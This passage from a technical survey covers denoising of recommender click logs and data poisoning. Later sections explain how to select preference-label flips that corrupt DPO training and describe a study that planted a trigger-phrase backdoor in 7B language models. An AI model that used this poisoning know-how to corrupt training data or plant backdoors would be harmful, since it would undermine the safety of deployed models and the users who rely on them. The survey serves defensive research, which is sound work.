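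Two further methods learn how much weight each click should get. *From Entity Reliability to Clean Feedback* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes SGDL, from 2022, as first identifying the clicks that a model memorizes early, then training an additional network to adjust the weights. BOD, from 2023, solves a two-level problem in which the inner level trains the recommender with given weights and the outer level changes the weights to improve performance on validation data. An attacker who optimizes fake profiles for injection also solves a two-level problem of this kind.

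These methods can take a lot of time and memory. Liu and colleagues left SGDL out of their comparison because it didn't finish in a reasonable time on datasets with over a million interactions. In their tests, DeCA needed up to 3.9 times as much memory as plain training, and BOD up to 2.6 times.

### Judging users and items separately

A single loss threshold for all users can also fail because people differ in how predictable they are. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Denoising Implicit Feedback for Robust Recommender System*, measured this on MIND, a log of news clicks, after adding random clicks equal to 30% of the originals. With cross-entropy loss, about 12% of the original clicks and 12% of the added ones had losses in the range where the two groups overlapped. With BPR loss, which trains the model on pairs of items, the figures were 20% and 18%. The groups overlapped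 mainly because some users' genuine clicks had higher losses than other users' false ones. When the researchers compared each user's clicks only with that user's other clicks, the overlap fell to about 4% of the original clicks and 3% of the added ones.

Their method, PLD, uses this without a fixed drop rate, which would remove 10% of a user's clicks even if none were mistaken. For each update, PLD draws a few items from the user's history, typically five, and picks one to train on with probability proportional to exp(−loss/τ). With τ = 0.1, an item whose loss is 0.3 higher than another's is about 20 times less likely to be picked. Zhang and colleagues prove that this favors genuine clicks over false ones, assuming that false clicks have a higher average loss and that genuine clicks greatly outnumber them.

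One test of PLD added three random interactions to every user's record in Gowalla, a log of visits to places. Recall@20 for matrix factorization fell from 0.1486 to 0.1046 with the added interactions. PLD raised it to 0.1358, recovering about 70% of the loss.

Liu and colleagues instead judge the reliability of users and items, because some people click on almost anything and some items are clickbait. The share of low-rated interactions ranged from 0% to 100% among both users and items, and groups of users or items with a larger share generally had a higher average loss. Their method, EARD, gives each interaction a weight based on the rank of its loss, then multiplies it by one factor for the user and another for the item. The user's factor depends on how their average loss ranks among users, and the item's factor on how its average loss ranks among items. For example, an interaction with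 a weight of 0.8, from a user with a factor of 1.5 and on an item with a factor of 0.5, ends up with a weight of 0.6.

The benefit of the additional factors depends on the recommender. For NeuMF on Yelp, NDCG@50 was 0.0332 with plain training, 0.0410 with the interaction weight alone and 0.0536 with all three factors. For GMF on the same data, NDCG@50 was 0.0575 with the interaction weight alone, and adding the other two factors didn't improve it.

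### Simulating mistakes to learn from them

All these methods have to infer which clicks are wrong, because real logs don't mark them. *ANCHOR* (June 2026) uses a language model to produce marked examples. The model reads descriptions of a user's past items and writes a profile of that user. It then acts as the user and picks items from a list of recommendations for a bad reason, such as an accidental tap, passing curiosity, a catchy title, popularity or a high position on the page.

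The researchers have a language model invent clicks for a sample of about 1,000 users. They then train a classifier to separate the invented clicks from the same users' real ones, and use it to clean the whole log. In a further stage, they show the language model which of its invented clicks the classifier missed, so that it can produce more like them. Four rounds of this gave the best results.

ANCHOR seems to work better when its simulated mistakes are realistic. With LightGCN, a recommender that represents users and items as a network, Recall@10 on the Book-Crossing dataset was 0.0667 without cleaning and 0.1084 with ANCHOR. When the researchers replaced the simulated clicks with random items, Recall@10 fell to 0.0537, which is worse than not cleaning the log. One weakness is that the classifier learns to treat all the sampled users' real clicks as clean, although some must be mistakes.

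### How much do denoisers help?

The following table compares some of the methods with plain training and with the best competing method in the same test. Datasets and list lengths differ between rows, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Method | Data, recommender and measure | Plain training | With the method | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated loss | Amazon-book, GMF, Recall@50 | 0.0610 | 0.0707 | 0.0682 (reweighted loss) |
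| PLD | MIND, matrix factorization, Recall@20 | 0.0658 | 0.0769 | 0.0716 (reweighted loss) |
| PLD | MIND, LightGCN, Recall@20 | 0.0817 | 0.0837 | 0.0812 (DeCA) |
| EARD | Yelp, NeuMF, Recall@50 | 0.0875 | 0.1306 | 0.1085 (UDT) |
| EARD | Amazon-book, GMF, Recall@50 | 0.0851 | 0.1193 | 0.1228 (UDT) |
| ANCHOR | Book-Crossing, LightGCN, Recall@10 | 0.0667 | 0.1084 | 0.0809 (LLaRD) |
| ANCHOR | MovieLens-1M, LightGCN, Recall@10 | 0.1559 | 0.2015 | 0.1903 (LLaRD) |

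UDT, a 2024 method, models a click in two stages, first willingness and then action. LLaRD, from 2025, uses a language model to infer preferences from item descriptions and reviews. The largest gain that Liu and colleagues report over any competing method is 27.01%, over UDT, for NDCG@50 with NeuMF on Yelp.

Older methods often do badly when other researchers test them. On MIND with matrix factorization, Zhang and colleagues found that the truncated loss raised Recall@20 from 0.0585 to 0.0612 when the model trained with cross-entropy, but lowered it from 0.0658 to 0.0359 with the BPR loss. They blame the drop on the greater overlap between genuine and false clicks under BPR. But they took the older methods' settings from the original papers, so some of the drop may come from settings that didn't suit the new task.

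DeCA's results vary even more. Its developers report that it beats plain training on four datasets, and in ANCHOR's tests it raised GMF's Recall@10 on Book-Crossing by 38%. But in the tests by Liu and colleagues, it cut GMF's Recall@50 on Yelp by more than half, from 0.1020 to 0.0466.

The baselines have also improved. In the 2020 paper, GMF reached a Recall@50 of 0.0830 on Yelp without denoising and 0.0871 with the truncated loss. Liu and colleagues, using a Yelp dataset of exactly the same size, got 0.1020 without denoising and 0.0900 with the truncated loss. For CDAE on Yelp and Amazon-book, they probably copied the scores for both versions of adaptive denoising training from the 2020 paper, since the scores match to four decimal places. But seven of their eight scores for plain CDAE are higher than in that paper. If so, comparing CDAE with and without denoising mixes the effect of denoising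 with differences between two experimental setups.

### What the tests count as noise

Researchers can't know for certain which clicks in a real log are mistakes, so they use substitutes:

| Test | What counts as noise | Share of the log |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive denoising training, Adressa | Reading time under 10 seconds | 59% |
| Adaptive denoising training, Yelp | Rating below 3 | 16% |
| Adaptive denoising training, Amazon-book | Rating below 3 | 7% |
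| DeCA, MovieLens-100k | Rating of 1 or 2 (4 and 5 count as clean) | – |
| EARD, MovieLens-1M | Rating of 3 or lower | 48% |
| PLD, robustness test | Interactions added at random | 10–50% of the genuine number |
| ANCHOR, robustness test | Added interactions described as "adversarial" | 5–20% added |

All of these can serve as rough measures, but they measure different things. Someone who opens a news article to check a football score may be satisfied after eight seconds, and a three-star rating can mean that a book was decent. The rating cutoff isn't always clear either. Liu and colleagues write that they count ratings of three or lower as noise, but their totals for Yelp and Amazon-book are identical to those of Wang and colleagues, who counted only ratings below three. Unless the datasets contain no three-star ratings, one of the two descriptions must be inaccurate.

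The main tests of PLD and ANCHOR measure how well the system predicts held-out interactions after cleaning. They don't label which of those interactions are noise, so the system is also scored on predicting any mistakes among them, and a higher score doesn't directly show that users would be more satisfied.

Ratings and reading time are misleading substitutes when engagement is fabricated, because they can count it as real preference. If a seller buys a five-star rating, every test that uses ratings treats it as a clean preference. A denoiser that kept all such ratings and removed only honest complaints would get a perfect score for identifying noise. A hired clicker can likewise pass a reading-time test by leaving the page open for eleven seconds.

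Adding interactions at random avoids this but spreads them thinly. On MIND, 10% noise means about 83,000 false clicks across 38,000 items, an average of about two per item, compared with 22 genuine ones. An attacker with fake accounts equal to 1% of MIND's users could put 384 false clicks on a single item. If that item had the average number of genuine clicks, about 95% of its clicks would be false.

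Random additions also lack the pattern that *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation* (2024) describes in injected profiles, where every fake user interacts with the target items. None of the denoising tests described here uses such profiles, except possibly ANCHOR's, whose account doesn't explain how the researchers chose the "adversarial" interactions. This is partly because denoising research has a different purpose. Wang and colleagues presented their work as a response to earlier robustness research, which had studied attacks and random noise but ignored real users' mistakes.

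### Errors as a scattered minority

These denoisers share three assumptions about errors. The first is that errors are a minority of the log. Wang and colleagues write that a log is unsuitable for training a recommender if this assumption fails, but by their own definition 59% of the clicks in the Adressa dataset are false. They suggest that this high share may be one reason denoising helped least on Adressa.

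Denoisers also rely on errors being scattered, with no large group of them biased in the same direction. DeCA relies on this most directly, because two models' predictions will match on an error that is common enough for both to learn. Honest mistakes aren't always scattered either. Liu and colleagues found that some items collect almost nothing but low ratings, which suggests that mistakes can cluster, and thousands of people may click on the same misleading title.

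The third assumption, that errors are harder to fit than true preferences, largely follows from the other two. An accidental click has a high loss because it contradicts what similar users did. Early loss curves support this fairly well on average, as do the higher losses of users and items with many low ratings. The evidence is much weaker for individual clicks, as the 10% precision on Amazon-book shows. A model can also learn a false preference without much difficulty if a few hundred coordinated accounts all express it.

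## Why do these corrections fail against a strategic injector?

Corrected losses and denoisers depend on assumptions about how errors arise, and an injector can deliberately break those assumptions. Simple arithmetic can show some of the failures. Others depend on how a model learns, so showing them requires experiments, and most of the relevant experiments use images or text instead of click logs.

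### When every error falls on one topic

Suppose a developer has 1,000 comparisons of chatbot answers, 100 on each of ten topics. Each comparison pairs an accurate answer with an inaccurate one, and honest annotators pick the accurate one 80% of the time. An adversary flips all 100 labels about vaccines and no others. The developer rechecks a random sample of labels, correctly estimates that 10% of all labels were flipped, and applies the formula for random flips, (observed share − 0.1) / 0.8.

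| Share of wins for the accurate answer | True | Observed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.125 |
| Each of the other nine topics | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.875 |
| Whole log | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

The correction makes the estimate for every topic worse. But it gets the average over the whole log exactly right, so a developer who checked only the average would think the correction had worked.

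The formula multiplies each share's distance from one half by 1/(1 − 2η), which is 1.25 at a flip rate η of 10%. On vaccines, the observed share is on the wrong side of one half, so the formula moves it further from the truth. The unbiased loss has the same problem because it builds the same correction into training.

The formula would work with a separate flip rate for each topic. For vaccines, the rate is 100%, so the formula gives (0.2 − 1) / (1 − 2) = 0.8. But the developer can't estimate these rates from the log alone and would have to recheck labels for each topic, which is feasible for ten topics but not for a million videos.

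Symmetric losses also fail on vaccines, because most of the labels there are false. A model trained with mean absolute error, a symmetric loss, would favor the inaccurate answer with complete confidence.

### Errors that don't average out

Even if the flip rate is the same everywhere, the corrections need errors to be independent. Suppose that everyone likes an item and each label has a 10% chance of flipping. The share of recorded dislikes should then be close to 10%, and the correction removes it. How close it gets depends on the correlation between errors. If each of m errors has variance σ² and any two of them have correlation ρ, their average has variance

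ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/m.

The second term shrinks as the log grows, but the first stays at ρσ². In this example σ² is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The table gives the typical distance between the recorded share of dislikes and the expected 10%, in percentage points.

| Correlation between errors | 100 labels | 10,000 labels | 1,000,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| 0.01 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
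| 0.1 | 9.9 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

With a correlation of 0.1 between labels, a million labels provide about as much information as ten independent ones. The correction then divides by 0.8, which raises the error from 9.5 points to 11.9.

This is still a fairly mild case, because the direction of the shared error is random. It describes honest mistakes with a common cause, such as a confusing button that appears only on some days. When the restaurant owner's nephew votes from fifty accounts, all the errors go in the direction he wants. That adds a constant bias, which the variance formula doesn't include.

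### False labels that are easy to learn

Denoisers don't need a flip rate, but they assume that false labels have a high loss. *Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) ties this assumption to the condition that most examples carrying a given label are labeled correctly. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion* (2021) uses a similar condition, that examples of each true class get the correct label more often than any particular wrong one. In CIFAR-10 tests that broke this second condition, false labels could have a lower loss than correct ones.

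Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *BadLabel*, deliberately broke the small-loss assumption. They trained a network on correctly labeled images for 120 passes through the data and tracked how badly each possible wrong label fit each image. They then selected the images with the worst-fitting wrong labels and gave each one its worst-fitting label.

The flipped labels were hard to spot, even though they were chosen to fit badly. Most were on typical images, far from the boundary between classes, and they formed clusters. Similar images presumably got the same wrong label, which gives a network a simple false rule to learn. With 40% of CIFAR-10 labels flipped this way, the false labels had lower losses than the correct ones after five training passes, and the two groups later became almost indistinguishable.

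The researchers tested eleven methods for learning from noisy labels, including Co-teaching, DivideMix, ProMix and SOP. Co-teaching trains two networks that pick low-loss examples for each other, DivideMix uses the loss to decide which labels to trust, and ProMix selects examples that appear clean. The table gives each method's best accuracy on clean test images.

| Method | 20% random | 20% chosen | 40% random | 40% chosen |
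|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 85.2% | 76.8% | 79.9% | 58.8% |
| Co-teaching | 89.2% | 80.4% | 84.8% | 56.8% |
| DivideMix | 96.2% | 84.8% | 95.1% | 58.4% |
| ProMix | 97.4% | 95.0% | 97.0% | 48.4% |
| SOP | 96.2% | 85.0% | 95.6% | 66.3% |

DivideMix almost completely repairs the damage when 40% of labels are flipped at random, but when an adversary chooses which labels to flip, it does no better than plain training. The same is true of six of the other ten methods. However, this adversary sees the whole clean dataset and can overwrite 40% of its labels, which is far more than a click farm can do.

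The case against small-loss denoising in recommenders is still mostly theoretical. Suppose that a few hundred fake accounts have similar histories and all click on the same item. The model can reduce the loss on all of these clicks by learning one pattern, so training strongly favors learning it. A football fan who really likes opera produces only a single unusual click, and the loss on it stays high for longer. A truncated loss would then discard his click and keep the fake ones. Because its drop rate rises only gradually, the model can also learn the fake pattern before the filter is fully active.

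How often this happens would depend on the recommender and on how similar the fake histories are. A denoising experiment with injected profiles could measure the frequency in particular cases.

### Fakes that hide one another

A platform can also look for records that are unusual in ways other than their loss, but it has to learn what is usual from the same log. A large enough group of fakes can change the standard the filter applies to them, an effect statisticians call masking.

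Suppose a filter discards watch times more than three standard deviations from a video's average. A hundred honest viewers average five minutes, with a standard deviation of one minute. If someone adds a single fake viewing of 60 minutes, it lies 9.8 standard deviations above the new average, and the filter removes it. Adding twelve such viewings instead raises the average to 10.9 minutes and the standard deviation to 17 minutes. Each is then only 2.9 standard deviations above the average, so the filter keeps all twelve.

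Making the fakes more extreme doesn't help the filter catch them. If identical fakes make up a share ε of the video's log, they are at most √((1 − ε)/ε) standard deviations from its average, which is less than three once ε exceeds 10%.

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) designed attacks on five filters for text and image data. Two of the filters measure how far an example is from the center of its class, one in every direction and the other only along the line between the two class centers. The other three flag examples that have a high loss, are far from their nearest neighbors, or fit the main patterns in the data poorly. Each filter removed the most suspicious 5% of each class, and the attacker could add fake examples equal to 3% of the clean data.

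The attacks use two ideas:

- **Put the fakes close together.** A fake with several others next to it has near neighbors, so the neighbor filter accepts it. The model also has more reason to fit the group, because learning one fake lowers the loss on all of them. For two common types of linear classifier, Koh and colleagues prove that if the filter's limits stay fixed and have a suitable shape, an attacker needs only two distinct fake examples, repeated as often as necessary.
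- **Treat the filter as a constraint.** The center of a class hardly moves when 3% of the data is fake, so clustering doesn't fool the filters that measure distance from it. The attacker instead searches for the most harmful examples that these filters still accept.

To get past the loss filter, the attacker can first choose a bad model that fits the training data well but makes many mistakes on new data. He then looks for fakes that steer training toward this model and have a low loss under it, so they look like good examples when the platform checks the losses.

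With the filters in place, adding 3% fake data (about 124 emails) raised a spam classifier's test error from 3% to 24%. A film review classifier's error rose from 12% to 29%. None of the earlier attacks that Koh and colleagues tested got past the filters, because the attackers hadn't taken filters into account.

The attacker in these tests knew the clean data, the test data and the training procedure. The classifiers were linear, and a fake email only had to be a plausible list of word counts, not readable text. A click farm knows much less about its target, but it can place small orders, watch how the ranking changes and adjust. Its fake viewing histories don't have to make sense to a human reader either.

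### Why some flipped preferences matter more than others

The pairs of answers used to train language models allow a more direct test, because researchers have tried several robust versions of DPO against label flips chosen by an attacker. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) works out the effect of one flip in a simplified, log-linear model. Offline RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback that the developer collects before training. A log-linear model describes each answer by a fixed list of numbers, called features, and training changes only the weight of each feature.

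Let v be the features of the preferred answer minus those of the rejected one, and let p be the probability that the model currently gives to the correct preference. The gradient of the DPO loss, which determines how training changes the weights, is

- −β(1 − p)v if the label is correct, and
- +βpv if someone has flipped it.

The difference is βpv + β(1 − p)v = βv. The model's state enters only through p, which cancels. For instance, if the model is 90% sure of the correct preference, a correct label pushes the weights toward v with strength 0.1β, and a flipped label pushes them away with strength 0.9β. If the model is undecided, both strengths are 0.5β. In both cases, the flip changes the push by βv.

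An attacker can therefore calculate the effect of every possible flip without retraining the model for each one. If two answers have nearly the same features, v is close to zero and flipping the label has little effect. The effects of multiple flips add up when their vectors point the same way and cancel when they point opposite ways.

To produce a particular model, the attacker calculates the clean data's gradient at that model and looks for a set of flips whose vectors sum to its negative, so that the total gradient there is zero. Finding the smallest such set is computationally hard in general, but a greedy algorithm can build a set by repeatedly picking the pair whose vector points closest to the direction of the remaining difference. The developer has some protection because each flip shifts the gradient by at most 2β, so a target with a clean gradient of length G requires at least G/(2β)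 flips.

In a real neural network, the features also change during training, so the effect of flipping a label changes with them. Yang and colleagues give a formula for this case, but the attacker can't calculate one fixed vector per pair and use it throughout training.

### The same number of flips, chosen three ways

The same researchers then used this result to design a defense. In October 2026, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, trained log-linear models on 160,000 pairs of answers from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset taken from Reddit. A small language model supplied 384 features for each answer. The researchers flipped 48,000 labels, or 30%, in one of three ways:

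- **Random:** every pair had the same chance of being picked.
- **High-impact:** they flipped the pairs with the longest vectors v, regardless of direction.
- **Targeted:** the greedy algorithm picked flips to move the model as far from its starting point as clean training would, but in the opposite direction.

They describe 30% as a severe stress test and not as an estimate of how common attacks are.

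Their proposed defense, Trim-K, removes the K pairs whose labels could do the most damage if flipped, without trying to guess which labels are false. Flipping a label reverses v but doesn't change its length, so an attacker can't hide a pair from Trim-K by flipping it. A softer version keeps these pairs but gives them less weight. The researchers also tried each version with a penalty for moving far from the starting weights.

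They compared these with four existing methods. Robust DPO, the unbiased correction by Chowdhury and colleagues, was given the true flip rate of 30%. DR-DPO gives high-loss pairs less weight, much like a denoiser. WDPO and KLDPO prepare a model for users whose preferences differ from those in the data, and KLDPO does this by giving high-loss pairs more weight.

The scores below are Kullback-Leibler divergences from a model trained on the clean data, averaged over 5,000 prompts with 100 candidate answers each. A score of 0 means the flips had no effect on the model's choices. The scores don't measure the quality of the answers.

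| Method | Random flips | High-impact flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Plain DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Robust DPO | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| DR-DPO | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| KLDPO | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
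| Soft Trim-K with penalty | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |

With plain DPO and the same number of false labels, the high-impact flips did nearly four times as much damage as the random ones, and the targeted flips did seven times as much.

Robust DPO was the best method against random flips and the worst against targeted ones, where it did almost four times as much harm as no defense. It was given the correct flip rate, so a bad estimate can't be the reason. The vaccine example suggests why it failed. At a flip rate of 30%, the correction adds 0.75 to the weight of every recorded pair. This restores the signal lost to random flips, but after a targeted attack the recorded pairs partly favor what the attacker wants, and the correction amplifies that too.

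DR-DPO did worse than plain DPO in all three tests, including the one with random flips, which is evidence against the small-loss assumption for preference data. Yang and colleagues note that a correct label can have a high loss because the comparison is difficult. They also note that once the model has started to fit the attacker's labels, the honest pairs that contradict them become harder to fit.

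Trim-K cut the damage from high-impact flips from 0.155 to 0.018. This was the most favorable test possible for Trim-K, because the attacker and the defender ranked the pairs by the same score and Trim-K removed exactly the pairs that the attacker had flipped. The remaining 0.018 comes from losing 30% of the data, since Trim-K gave the same result when it removed 48,000 pairs from a clean log.

The targeted attack spread its flips more widely. Trim-K removed only 42% of them, so it also threw out 27,768 honest pairs, and about 25% of the remaining labels were still false. Trim-K did slightly worse than plain DPO. Adding the penalty lowered the score to 0.118, but the penalty alone lowered it to 0.130, so trimming contributed only a small part of the improvement.

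WDPO and KLDPO scored about 0.1 under every attack. They also scored 0.096 and 0.089 on clean data, so a developer using them would lose nearly as much performance without an attacker as with one. WDPO scored better than any other method against the targeted flips, though that comparison covers only one attack.

### Selected pairs in larger language models

These experiments used a small log-linear model, so the exact results may not carry over to a chatbot. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested DPO on versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma with about seven billion parameters each. They trained the models on 42,537 pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness dataset.

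In their most effective attack, the researchers trained a model on the clean data, then flipped the pairs where this model most strongly preferred the chosen answer. In one version, they also added a trigger phrase to the end of the prompts in the flipped pairs, so that a model trained on the corrupted data would learn to give harmful answers whenever the phrase appeared. Such a hidden response to a trigger is called a backdoor.

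The table shows the results for Llama 2 after five passes through the data. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. The other measure uses a reward model trained on clean data to estimate how much worse the answers became when the trigger was present.

| Share poisoned | GPT-4 rating, random pairs | GPT-4 rating, selected pairs | Reward loss, random pairs | Reward loss, selected pairs |
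|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 | 0.08 | 2.46 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 | 0.36 | 2.95 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 | 3.02 | 5.55 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 | 4.26 | 5.80 |

Pathmanathan and colleagues conclude that corrupting a selected 0.5% of the data, or about 212 pairs, is roughly as effective as corrupting 4–5% at random. By GPT-4's ratings, the selected attack does match the random 4% attack. By the reward measure, it does less damage than either random attack. Selection clearly helps, but how much depends on the measure.

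Without a trigger, the attack needs far more data. Flipping a selected 25% of the labels had about the same effect as flipping a random 50%, which removes all information about which answer people preferred. That is still a strong result for the attacker, but the researchers consider flipping that many labels impractical.

They also tested whether they could identify poisoned pairs by their loss, using a Mistral model trained with 5% poisoned data. Removing the 10% of pairs with the highest loss missed most of the poisoned pairs, however the attacker had chosen them. Removing the 10% with the lowest loss caught about 60% of the pairs selected by the main attack, so about three in ten of the removed pairs were poisoned. Removing low-loss pairs didn't work well against random poisoning or an attack that selected pairs by their gradients. A developer who doesn't know the attack wouldn't know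 whether to remove the high-loss or the low-loss pairs.

An attacker also has to know something about which pairs influence the target model. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their most influential 0.5% of pairs, but Llama 2 shared almost none with either. Someone who selects pairs using the wrong model might therefore do little better than choosing at random. Flipping existing labels also requires an insider or a dishonest annotator.

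### When methods for random errors still help

Some methods designed for random errors also help against attacks, particularly small or careless ones. In the *BadLabel* tests, ProMix reached 95% accuracy with 20% of labels flipped adversarially, compared with 77% for plain training. Most of the other methods also helped at that level. But with 40% flipped, ProMix fell to 48%, ten points below plain training at the same level, so a method that works against a small attack may fail against a larger one.

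A defense can also exploit the pattern a particular attack leaves in the data. Zhang and colleagues noticed that their false labels had low losses early in training but were unusually sensitive to small changes in the label. They modified DivideMix to detect this pattern, and its accuracy when the attack flipped 40% of the labels rose from 58% to 87%. The attack was not designed to evade this defense, so the result is weak evidence of how the defense would perform against an attacker who knows about it.

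Filters work well against attackers who don't account for them, as in Koh and colleagues' tests of older attacks. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (2018) proposes finding malicious labels by comparing examples with their nearest neighbors. This should catch deliberately flipped labels when most of the examples around them are correctly labeled. It wouldn't help against the vaccine attack, where the neighboring labels are also false.

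A filter may limit what an attacker gains even if he can evade it. If he has to keep his fakes close to the center of a class, he can't use more extreme ones. Similarly, Facebook's lockstep detector would have forced a seller to deliver likes slowly.

Defending against a small attack can also make the result worse. Yang and colleagues repeated the targeted attack with smaller budgets on three preference datasets of 6,000 pairs each. This time they measured divergence over only two candidate answers, so the scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. On the Reddit data, plain DPO scored 0.015 when 5% of the labels were attacked, and adding the penalty doubled the score to 0.030. At 30%, plain DPO scored 0.110 and the penalty reduced it to 0.043. On that dataset, the penalty began to help at a budget of about 10%, where the two scores were almost equal.

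## Why are new and rarely seen items the easiest to corrupt?

To promote an item, a seller only has to outweigh the honest data about it, and most items have very little. Some are new, so few people have had a chance to respond to them; these are called cold-start items. Others, called long-tail items, may have been available for years, but hardly anyone comes across them. Their name refers to the long, flat end of a graph that sorts items by popularity.

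*Enhancing Embedding Representation Stability in Recommendation Systems with Semantic ID* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Meta's system for ranking ads, the top 0.1% of ads get 25% of all impressions, the next 5.5% get half, and the other 94.4% share the remaining quarter. An average ad in the top group therefore gets about 940 times as many impressions as an average ad in the bottom group. Half of the ads also leave the system within six days, so many probably disappear before the system has learned much about them.

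### A fixed share of a small number

If an item has n honest records and an injector adds k fake ones, the local contamination share is

k / (n + k).

Suppose that 55% of honest viewers like an item, and a rival has a like rate of 60%. After 20 honest impressions, the item has 11 likes. Three fake likes bring it to 14 out of 23, or 60.9%, which puts it ahead of the rival. In the earlier example, the item with 1,000 honest impressions needed 126 fake likes.

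In general, if the item's honest like rate is p and the rival's is r, the injector needs

k > n(r − p) / (1 − r), which makes the local contamination share more than (r − p) / (1 − p).

The second expression doesn't contain n, so here it equals 0.05/0.45, or 11.1%, whether the item has a hundred impressions or a million. With 20 impressions the actual share is 13%, because the injector can only add whole likes. Since the share stays nearly constant, an item with less honest data needs proportionally fewer fakes.

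Fake likes are also harder to notice on an item with few impressions. Three honest viewers in a row would all like this item about one time in six, so three consecutive likes don't show that any are fake. A run of 126 would almost never happen by chance, so the injector would have to spread those likes out to avoid notice. After 20 honest impressions, the item's like rate would be above 60% by chance about one time in four, so a platform that investigated every such case would mostly be investigating honest sellers.

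### How the model and the page add to the problem

Most recommenders don't rank by raw like rates but fit a vector of numbers to each user and item. A version with only one number per item shows why rare items are unstable. Suppose that the model predicts the same rating q for everyone, and that training minimizes the squared errors plus a penalty of λq². The best q is the sum of the ratings divided by n + λ, and one new rating x changes it by

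(x − q) / (n + λ + 1).

With λ = 1, adding a rating moves the estimate a sixth of the way toward the new rating if the item already has four ratings, and about a thousandth of the way if it has 1,000. Real vectors have many numbers, and the injector can influence their direction through the other items his fake accounts rate.

*Multi-agent Attacks for Black-box Social Recommendations* (2023) provides some experimental support for this sensitivity. A preliminary test added ten fake users whose histories came from items of different popularity. Histories full of cold-start items reduced the recommender's overall accuracy most, while histories of popular items could improve it.

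Parts of the product can magnify a small early signal. Many systems give rarely shown items an exploration bonus, an addition to the score that gets them shown often enough for the system to learn about them. New items then compete for this exposure while each has only a few votes, so three fake likes may decide which one gets it. A trending list that ranks items by growth has a similar weakness. Eighteen extra likes a day are a tenfold increase for an item that normally gets two, and an increase of less than 1% for one that gets 2,000. (The exposure can then bring in real clicks, which makes early manipulation more valuable still.)

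### Rare, random and popular targets at the same budget

Experiments with fake accounts only partly support this arithmetic. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Neighborhood-based Recommender Systems*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2019) attacked a recommender that suggests items rated by the 30 users most similar to each person. Before the attack, the cold target items had fewer than five ratings and appeared in under 0.1% of users' top-20 lists, while the warm targets appeared in more than 10%.

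*Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Huang, Mu and colleagues, 2021) attacked NeuMF and counted how often the target items appeared in the top ten. It compared random targets with unpopular ones, which had fewer than 6, 10 or 12 ratings depending on the dataset. In both studies, the attacker knew the algorithm and the data and used optimization to choose the filler items.

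The table shows hit ratios before and after the attack. The budget is 1% of the real users in the neighborhood tests and 5% in the NeuMF tests.

| Recommender and data | Fake accounts | Rare targets | Random targets | Warm targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighborhood, FilmTrust | 15 | 0.01% → 8.27% | 0.58% → 8.81% | 39.97% → 48.04% |
| Neighborhood, MovieLens-100k | 9 | 0% → 0.40% | 0.57% → 2.02% | 24.72% → 29.70% |
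| Neighborhood, Amazon video | 24 | 0.04% → 12.09% | 0.36% → 13.04% | 18.97% → 30.90% |
| NeuMF, MovieLens-100k | 47 | 0% → 2.06% | 0.25% → 1.51% | – |
| NeuMF, Last.fm music | 35 | 0.03% → 1.61% | 0.24% → 2.43% | – |
| NeuMF, MovieLens-1M | 302 | 0% → 0.60% | 0.17% → 0.99% | – |

Both papers emphasize relative gains, which are much larger for rare items. On FilmTrust, the hit ratio rose by a factor of 827 for cold items and 1.2 for warm items, but both gained about eight percentage points. On MovieLens-100k, the neighborhood attack added 5.0 points for warm films and only 0.4 for cold ones, even though each cold film had more than twice as many fake ratings as honest ones.

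The difference probably arises because this recommender scores an item by adding up the neighbors' ratings, weighted by similarity, without dividing by the number of people who rated it. Suppose an item needs ratings from ten of a user's 30 neighbors to reach the top 20. Two fake neighbors are enough if eight real ones have rated it, but ten are needed if none have. Honest ratings therefore help the injector here, whereas they dilute the fake ones when items are ranked by average like rate.

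Even a low hit ratio can be valuable to a seller. The average film in MovieLens-100k appears in about 0.6% of top-ten lists, because each list has ten places for 1,682 films. The attack on NeuMF raised films that had appeared in nobody's list to more than three times that rate. On the Amazon data, 24 fake accounts lifted cold videos past the 10% mark that Chen and colleagues use to define warm items.

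Huang and colleagues suggest that rare items gain more in relative terms because few similar items rise with them and compete for the same places. In absolute terms, their unpopular targets gained more points than random ones on MovieLens-100k but fewer on the other two datasets.

Both studies find that sparser datasets are more vulnerable. The Amazon videos average about nine ratings each and the MovieLens-100k films about 59, so a target item in the Amazon data has fewer honest ratings to offset the fake ones and weaker competition from other items. The datasets also differ in other ways, so sparsity may not be the only reason.

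### When popular items gain more

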